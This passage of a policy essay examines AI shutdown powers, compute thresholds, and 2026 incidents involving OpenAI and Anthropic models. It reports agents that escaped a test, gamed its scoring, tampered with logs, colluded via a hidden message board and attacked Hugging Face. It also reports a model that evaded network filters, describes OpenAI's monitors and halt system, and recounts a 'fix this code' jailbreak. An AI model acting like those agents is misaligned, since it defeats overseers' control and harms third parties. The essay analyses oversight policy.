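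This kind of model suits harms that already happen, because it can be checked against new cases each year. Loss of control is harder to model. An AI model might act against its instructions, get past its monitors, copy itself somewhere nobody can reach and then do lasting damage. The British tests in July provide a rate for the first step, but a modeller would have to guess how much lower it is with the safeguards on. There are no cases from which to estimate the final step, where one company's failure becomes permanent for everyone.

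## Whether monitoring and shutdown orders would work

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, a government wouldn't know whether a chip register or a shutdown order would lower it. To lower it, officials would have to identify the dangerous systems and still have access to them after something had gone wrong.

### Training compute as a sign of danger

Many AI rules apply to models based on how much compute was used to train them, because a developer can estimate that figure before the model exists. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high,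 and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do.

A day later, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on counting compute. One commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models, so its strongest, Fable and Mythos, could have used more. Nesov suggested that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer methods cut the requirement by a factor of three, a rival would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Both figures are guesses, and Kaplan has warned that outsiders tend to guess too high.

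A limit of 10²⁶ would therefore miss many models that regulators presumably want to cover. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower and would still catch most of them. It is weakest against hidden clusters, because Scher and colleagues aren't sure that inspectors could find a site with 1,000 H100s. Whether such a site could train a dangerous model depends on how much compute that model needs.

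| Size of run | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Time on 1,000 H100s | When it would match a 10²⁶ run of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | 8 years | Now |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 9.5 months | In about 2 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 29 days | In about 4 years |

The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. If it does, by the end of 2028 a hidden cluster that is nearly harmless today could train something like a current Claude model in under ten months.

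Supporters of thresholds can reply that regulators could lower them. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, and the treaty's technical body could revise its limits too. That would work for a while, but on the same trend a limit set in January is three times too lenient by December, and nobody can recall an open-weight model trained in the meantime. Each cut also brings more organisations under the rules, since few can spend $139 million on one training run but many universities could find $1.4 million.

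Running a finished model is getting cheaper even faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, a job that costs $1,300 today would cost $100 next year and about $8 the year after. A rule about training does not address this fall in running costs. A cap on chip ownership also becomes weaker to the extent that better software lets each chip do more work.

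Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so a regulator might learn more from a company's total compute, and how the company divides it, than from the size of any single run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to measure this. Each company would log the chip-hours, model and purpose of each job, convert chip-hours on different chips to a common unit, and publish the share used to make models more capable. In their example, that share is 66% normally and 20% during a slowdown. They concede that a company could cheat the basic version, but argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tried hard to cheat.

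Another candidate is "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer commit to stop at certain levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

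OpenAI's internal rules are based on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older safety framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. In August the company tightened its monitoring of a forthcoming model, Astra, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Regulators care about a model's abilities, but nobody can test them until training has produced something to test. A sensible rule would probably use both measures, requiring tests for models above a low compute threshold and basing any further action on the results.

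### What $100 million of computing buys

If only the final training run counts towards the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, a company could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations for about $69 million and stay exempt. This assumes that an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and costs $2 an hour. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so a run would reach the threshold at about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

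The amount of computing that $100 million buys depends on the rental price of chips. At $3 an hour it buys 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at $1 it buys 1.4 × 10²⁶. The bill's threshold matches the usual 10²⁶ only at $1.44 an hour. The Secretary would determine the market price, which would be hard because newer chips cost more to rent but do more work per hour, and large customers negotiate discounts. On one reading of the text, a model could stop being covered as prices fall. A model that took 60 million chip-hours would be covered at $2 an hour, when the computing costs $120 million, but not at $1.50, when it costs $90 million.

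The meaning of "developed" matters more than the price. If the Secretary counts experiments and abandoned runs, a company that spent $69 million on its final run and the same again on experiments would be well over the threshold. Developers also make new models by training old ones further, and the bill has no rule on whether the old model's compute counts towards the new one. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both work this way. Whether the law covers some of the Claude models Kaplan describes could depend on how an official answered these questions.

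### Systems that an order would miss

A company can switch off a model only on computers it controls. To stop an open-weight model, officials would have to find everyone running it, and chip monitoring could miss some of them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, and the draft treaty would leave anyone with up to 16 unmonitored. Running thousands of copies would require a data centre, where a cloud company could cut off the user's access. Controls could therefore limit the scale of an attack by an open-weight model, even if they couldn't stop the model altogether.

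Lieu's bill has no nationality test, so a foreign company with a large enough service could be covered. But a fine or court order has little force against a company with no staff or property in the United States, and the bill does not let the Secretary make American network operators block a foreign service.

That gap may occasionally be useful. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. A government that blocked foreign models in an emergency might deprive the people under attack of a model they need to defend themselves.

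The most capable models may be ones that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 discusses an internal system called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover an internal model like this. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk more broadly, including the danger from developing or storing a model as well as from deploying it, but it doesn't create the emergency power that Lieu wants.

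Some AI services may be too important to switch off, even if the government is able to do so. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The bill envisages moving customers to an earlier version of the model. This works if the fault is new, but an earlier version from the same developer may well have the same fault.

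Shutdown orders would be especially awkward for models that do security work. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If a company uses one model to monitor another and the monitor misbehaves, an order to shut it down would leave the other model unmonitored. The company would need a second monitor ready to take over, preferably built on a different model.

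### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the best available case for judging these powers, because investigators have described what the AI agents did and OpenAI has described its response. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Agents running on these models escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

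Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within four hours the agents had worked out how to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated through an unauthorised message board.

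METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. At least one agent recognised that another agent's activity was malicious and decided not to take part.

A chip register would have made no difference. OpenAI is one of the best-known AI companies, so nobody needed to search for its computers. Officials would have learned from a report on the training run that a new model existed, but they could hardly have predicted from it what hundreds of copies would do together in a badly isolated test. Inspectors measuring power and network traffic at the data centre would probably have seen nothing unusual either.

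Mandatory reporting under Lieu's bill would have come too late. Even if OpenAI had known about the incident on 7 July, the bill's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 22 July, a day after the company announced the incident publicly.

Reporting might have been more useful in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on a government health statistics portal, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Whether a 15-day deadline would have helped depends on when OpenAI found out.

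Reports of earlier incidents could have helped more than a report of this one. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log every case and investigate the causes of the worst. The AI Incident Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill published by Moran's office, would also cover some near misses, in which only luck or an outsider's action prevented serious harm. An official who had read many such reports in June might have asked OpenAI how well it had isolated its tests. This is speculative, but it is the most plausible way a government power could have prevented the break-in.

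It is doubtful that the Secretary could have issued a shutdown order, because the attack grew out of a test and the bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". Even if the red-teaming ended when the agents escaped, OpenAI could have claimed that the second exclusion still applied, because the bill doesn't define the term. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better candidate for an order than the unreleased model, if OpenAI's revenue from Sol met the bill's requirement.

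Even with clear authority, the Secretary would have needed to learn of the attack while it was happening to stop it. An order after the incident would have added little, because OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

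Closer monitoring of the agents inside OpenAI would have had the best chance of stopping the attack early. The company says its monitors focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on its main reinforcement-learning runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

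Under those rules, an alert at the first breach would have stopped the activity in about an hour, rather than days, if the monitor had detected it. The agent that stayed out had written that the activity was malicious, and a monitor can detect a remark like that. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports Pachocki's warning that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. According to the article, the monitors need extra computing equal to 20% of that used by the work they monitor. A government could require every leading developer to run such monitors without tracking any chips outside those companies.

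### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026 without a government order. In August it announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety. Days earlier, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Each company judged its own safety, and OpenAI risked falling behind by pausing. A government order could bind both, but Lieu's bill wouldn't authorize one because its shutdown power doesn't cover training.

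The second pause followed a failed shutdown. On 20 September an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved.

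According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and hours later the public learned that it had paused training of its latest models. Three days later, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. It admitted that this documentation could not yet be as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear plants.

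In November OpenAI described a replacement for the mechanism that had failed. Its *Control Room* explains that a central system now tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When the monitors flag a job, they send its number to the central system. The next time the job tries to run the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay occurs because stored permissions take up to 35 seconds to expire, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again.

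This is much better than what OpenAI had in September, but the slow response to the alert was a bigger problem than the 35-second halt. If 1,200 agents each take one action every five seconds, they take 8,400 actions in 35 seconds. They would take about 260,000 in the 18 minutes that passed in September before anyone acknowledged the alert. OpenAI would therefore reduce the damage more by noticing trouble sooner than by cutting the halt to zero.

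The system also works only on OpenAI's own computers, so it can't stop a copy that a model or a thief has placed somewhere else. It covers research jobs, which Lieu's bill mostly leaves out. OpenAI says the services it offers customers have their own arrangements for taking a model down.

### What nobody has tried

Outsiders have only begun to check these systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, started in November, in which researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company. They will examine its safeguards and monitoring as well as its models.

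How much the public learns from such visits depends on the contract. OpenAI removed little that mattered from METR's account of the July attack. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. An official with a subpoena could see everything, though the public might still see very little.

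Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is the closest thing to a trial of a government shutdown order, but the company didn't fight the order and the models didn't resist. Nobody knows how long a shutdown would take if a company's lawyers contested it, if a model had already copied itself elsewhere, or if hospitals and power companies relied on the service.

Governments could test whether some of these powers work before an emergency. Sobel's amendment in Britain would make data centres hold regular shutdown exercises. Lieu's bill has no such requirement, although the Secretary might add one by rule. OpenAI discovered only after a model had escaped that its automatic shutdown didn't work, a fault that a routine drill might have revealed earlier.

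## What the powers would cost and how they could be misused

Even a shutdown that works perfectly harms the people who were using the system. The best evidence of how much comes from June 2026, when an American export-control order took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide for about 19 days. The evidence for other harms, such as security holes, leaked secrets and political retaliation, comes mostly from other disputes, some of them decades old.

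### How two models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed the order that set up voluntary government tests before release, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the launch several times and they hadn't objected.

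Within two days Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. An essay from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, describes the method. Amazon's researchers took software with known flaws, added more, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. In one case, by Anthropic's account, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

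Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios. On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. When Anthropic didn't, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

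The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter didn't mention a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for everybody to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

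A company that already knew its customers' nationalities could have kept its American users online. Identity checks take away users' anonymity, but in this case they would have made the shutdown much narrower.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

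### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports a longer deadline than Anthropic's side does.

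| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw the models voluntarily | 24 hours | 90 minutes |
| Response to the request | Anthropic refused to fix the problem | Officials gave no details, and Anthropic never refused |
| Seriousness of the jailbreak | It made a "cyber weapon" operable | It exposed minor flaws that weaker models also find |
| Basis for the order | The government's own assessment of the risk | As far as Anthropic knew, one report of a narrow jailbreak |

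Either deadline left enough time to withdraw the models but not to fix them, because the new classifier took about two weeks of work.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic chose both the tests and the expert, and the tests don't show what the technique might have achieved on harder targets, but the government has published no evidence.

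The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and went only to selected partners. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the model. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for an earlier version, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. If concern about Chinese access was the real reason for the order, it may have been more sensible than it looked, but nobody outside the government can check.

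Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. When members asked who had assessed the risk, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers have since tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

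### What the outage cost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the losses, and Anthropic's statements give no figure. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company's share prospectus warned that similar orders could do "significant reputational harm", but the revenue losses it mentioned related to an earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

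The closest thing to an estimate is FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compares one forecaster's predictions before and after the order. The forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The chance that the company would go public by then fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low-end estimate of its value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of this decline reversed after the order ended, and Anthropic priced its shares in November, earlier than forecast. The order apparently did the company little lasting financial harm, but these figures don't measure the effect on its customers.

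Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so most of them lost only the advantage of the best model over the next best. They had also had Fable 5 for just three days, which isn't long enough to build much around it. For both reasons, the disruption in June was probably smaller than it would be if a government shut down a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year.

The order still hurt some users. Legion, a litigation-technology start-up with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. It said that each day without Fable disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. CEPA argues that the order hurt people who defend computer networks, because their daily work is finding flaws,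 fixing them and testing the repairs. The settlement left them with a lasting problem, since Anthropic says the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

The greater harm may be lost trust in American AI suppliers. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, predicts that careful customers will split their work among several suppliers and hesitate before using American models for anything critical. She adds that foreign governments learned that Washington can cut them off without warning. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the June 2026 order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so the order probably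 changed the advertising more than the product. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on a large model marketplace in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. That rise began 18 months before the order, so the order can't explain it.

### Too much power or too little law

Critics say the events of June showed how easily officials can abuse a shutdown power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. He also assumed that a person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commerce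 Department had said the opposite about online software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more generous, calling the legal theory plausible on its face. But the order took effect immediately, whether or not it was lawful, and the government withdrew it a week after Legion went to court. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before contesting it, so a government with a weak legal case can still get what it wants for several weeks.

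The same facts can support a new law. Anthropic itself says that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set the standards. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored competing AI bills, both signed a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The letter asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to restore access. A good statute would require officials to answer those questions when they issue an order.

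Critics are right that officials acted on evidence nobody could test. Officials could do this because no law told them how to act, as supporters of a statute point out. But Lieu's bill would still let officials use export controls, and Kessler has told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme.

### How governments have used internet shutdowns

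Governments have far more experience of switching off the internet than of switching off AI. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 government-ordered shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, put the cost of that year's major shutdowns at $7.69 billion. It multiplied the length of each outage by an estimate of how much economic activity depends on the internet, so the figure is rough. It overstates the loss when people do their work a day later, and leaves out harms such as someone being unable to call an ambulance.

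Many governments justify internet shutdown powers by citing riots or terrorism, then use them for much less serious problems. Iraq and Syria have repeatedly cut off the internet to stop school pupils cheating in exams. India is the most useful comparison because it is a democracy with legal safeguards. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that officials must publish shutdown orders and keep them proportionate and temporary. Access Now still counted 84 shutdowns there in 2024, more than in any country except Myanmar, and Indian officials have often failed to publish the orders.

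An AI shutdown would usually do less harm than an internet shutdown. People cut off from one model can use another, and they can still call a doctor or organise a protest. An AI shutdown would also be harder to use against a crowd in one city. But India's internet shutdowns show the limits of written safeguards. Once shutdowns become routine administrative acts, officials order them often, and courts review few of the orders in time to help the people affected.

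### Clipper and the security of built-in controls

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with a court's permission. The government would split a copy of each chip's unique key between two agencies, so that neither could eavesdrop alone. During a call, the chip sent a block of data that identified it to investigators, and the receiving chip would not work if the block failed a check.

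Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the check was only 16 bits long. That gives 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 40 minutes. The call would then stay encrypted, and the police could not identify the key. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up within a few years.

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users block the government's access, although people often cite Clipper as proof that built-in access lets criminals in. His finding is just as relevant to AI chips, because a smuggler could use a similar flaw to evade a location check or an off switch.

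There are better examples of intruders using official access. In 2004 and 2005 someone tapped about 100 mobile phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by secretly activating wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's exchanges. In 2024 American officials found that hackers linked to China had broken into US telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

Rules that weaken security can also do harm long after a government abandons them. In the 1990s the United States let companies export encryption software only if the encryption was weakened. It relaxed the limits around 2000, but many programs still supported the weak encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using it, and then read traffic that people thought was secure.

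Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made a similar argument about AI chips in an August 2025 post. He wrote that a hardware kill switch would be a single point of failure and a permanent flaw that the chip's owner couldn't control. Phone owners can choose to turn on software that finds or wipes a lost phone, but a chip's owner couldn't remove a switch built into the hardware. Nvidia wants to sell chips without restrictions, but it also had recent evidence that suspicion alone can hurt sales. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold there.

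There is a strong security argument against chips that need a regular digital licence to keep running. A thief who stole the key that signs the licences could misuse it. An attacker might not need the key, because blocking the servers that issue licences would eventually stop every chip that depended on them. Accidents are also a danger, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

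Nvidia's argument is much weaker against other proposals. Location checks don't require a way to disable a chip, and companies could comply with the AI Kill Switch Act without special hardware. But a company that builds a fast way to stop every copy of a model still has to protect that control from hackers.

### Secrets and private data

Inspectors can leak what they learn. A competitor who obtained a cloud company's reports on how much compute each customer used would learn who was training a large model and roughly when it might be ready. The draft treaty would go further by letting Chinese inspectors see American training code. Senator Warner's proposal would give the NSA its own copy of each new frontier model.

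The NSA has lost dangerous software before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published one of the agency's hacking tools, which exploited a flaw in Windows. A month later criminals used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which led British hospitals and clinics to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Testing a model on its developer's own computers would avoid making another copy, but the developer might then be able to watch or influence the tests.

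Users would also lose privacy. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said this carried "real costs" with customers. Anthropic chose that policy itself, but a law requiring companies to detect misuse or suspend suspicious users would push others toward similar policies. For a law firm or a hospital, 30 days of stored conversations is a serious risk. Monitoring only chips and electricity would require far less personal information.

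### Who gains control

Officials with power over AI could decide who benefits from it as well as who has to stop. In the last days of June, Lutnick's list determined which organisations could use the model that Anthropic considered the best in the world at finding software flaws. Maldonado says the list had roughly 100 organisations, all American. A company on the list could use the model to repair its systems, while a competitor not on the list couldn't.

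The order also influenced companies that hadn't received one. OpenAI limited its next release to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to. One person told Axios that the June letter amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House. If that is right, officials may rarely need to use the power, which would make abuse hard to detect.

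Companies may also try to use the shutdown power against competitors. Amazon develops its own models, and its warning led to a rival product's withdrawal. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted this outcome. It owns a large stake in Anthropic, and Jassy reportedly stressed that he was worried about every leading developer's models. But the next company to report a competitor might have worse motives, so officials would need to test its claim before acting. Maldonado also worries that companies will share fewer vulnerabilities if disclosing them can lead to a recall.

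Scott Alexander has argued that regulating chips need not be dystopian. Regulation would have to affect only a few people, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and officials can inspect their data centres without learning anything about what ordinary people do at home. Governments already track explosives and enriched uranium without watching everyone. Private control of AI is also highly concentrated, so public oversight could limit the power of a few executives.

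Regulators could inspect AI computing without watching the general public, because only a few companies own the large machines. This is a good answer to the claim that any monitoring leads to a police state. It is a less complete answer to the worry that a bad government would misuse the powers, because a small number of owners is also easier to coerce. A president who wanted to control what AI models told the public would have to pressure only a handful of companies. The argument also weakens if training becomes cheaper and regulators have to watch smaller machines.

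### Retaliation and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that officials can turn a national-security power against a company they dislike. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to Gulf Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, a label no administration had put on an American business before. The designation stops military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

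Hegseth's statements helped Anthropic's case, because he had called Claude "exquisite" a few days before he announced the designation and attacked the company's rhetoric in the announcement. Anthropic sued in two courts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that dozens of researchers from its competitors OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic.

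In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The two designations rest on different laws, so both rulings could in principle stand. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling was still in force in mid-November.

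The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for shutdown laws. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Lieu's bill would require developers to keep a very strong form of that ability, and a general would have good reason to worry about a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the June order was also retaliation. Fortune (2026) reports that Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government sent no similar letter to developers of models that could find the same flaws. On the other hand, the complaint came from Anthropic's own investor, officials had separate worries about Chinese access, and they lifted the controls in under three weeks. An administration official also told Axios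 that no other model had reached Mythos's level. When an order gives no reasons, a company that has often quarrelled with the government will always have grounds to suspect retaliation.

### What would make abuse harder

Maldonado proposes that officials give a company written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, set deadlines and a way to appeal. She bases this on a practice in software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the maker in confidence and allows a fixed period for a repair. Officials would go further only if the repair failed, starting with milder steps such as blocking one ability or limiting access to approved users.

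She says the return of Mythos 5 to vetted organisations proves that narrower options existed. That is true of Mythos, which already had a short list of users, but Anthropic couldn't have vetted Fable's users in an evening. A narrower response for Fable would have been to block the particular behaviour. That took about two weeks to arrange, so officials would have had to decide whether the model was safe enough to leave running in the meantime.

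To make that decision easier, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would probably score high on ease, since it took little more than a request to fix some code, and low on added ability, since other models could do the same. So whether the scale would have justified a shutdown depends on how much weight each part gets, and companies that might face a shutdown shouldn't set those weights by themselves.

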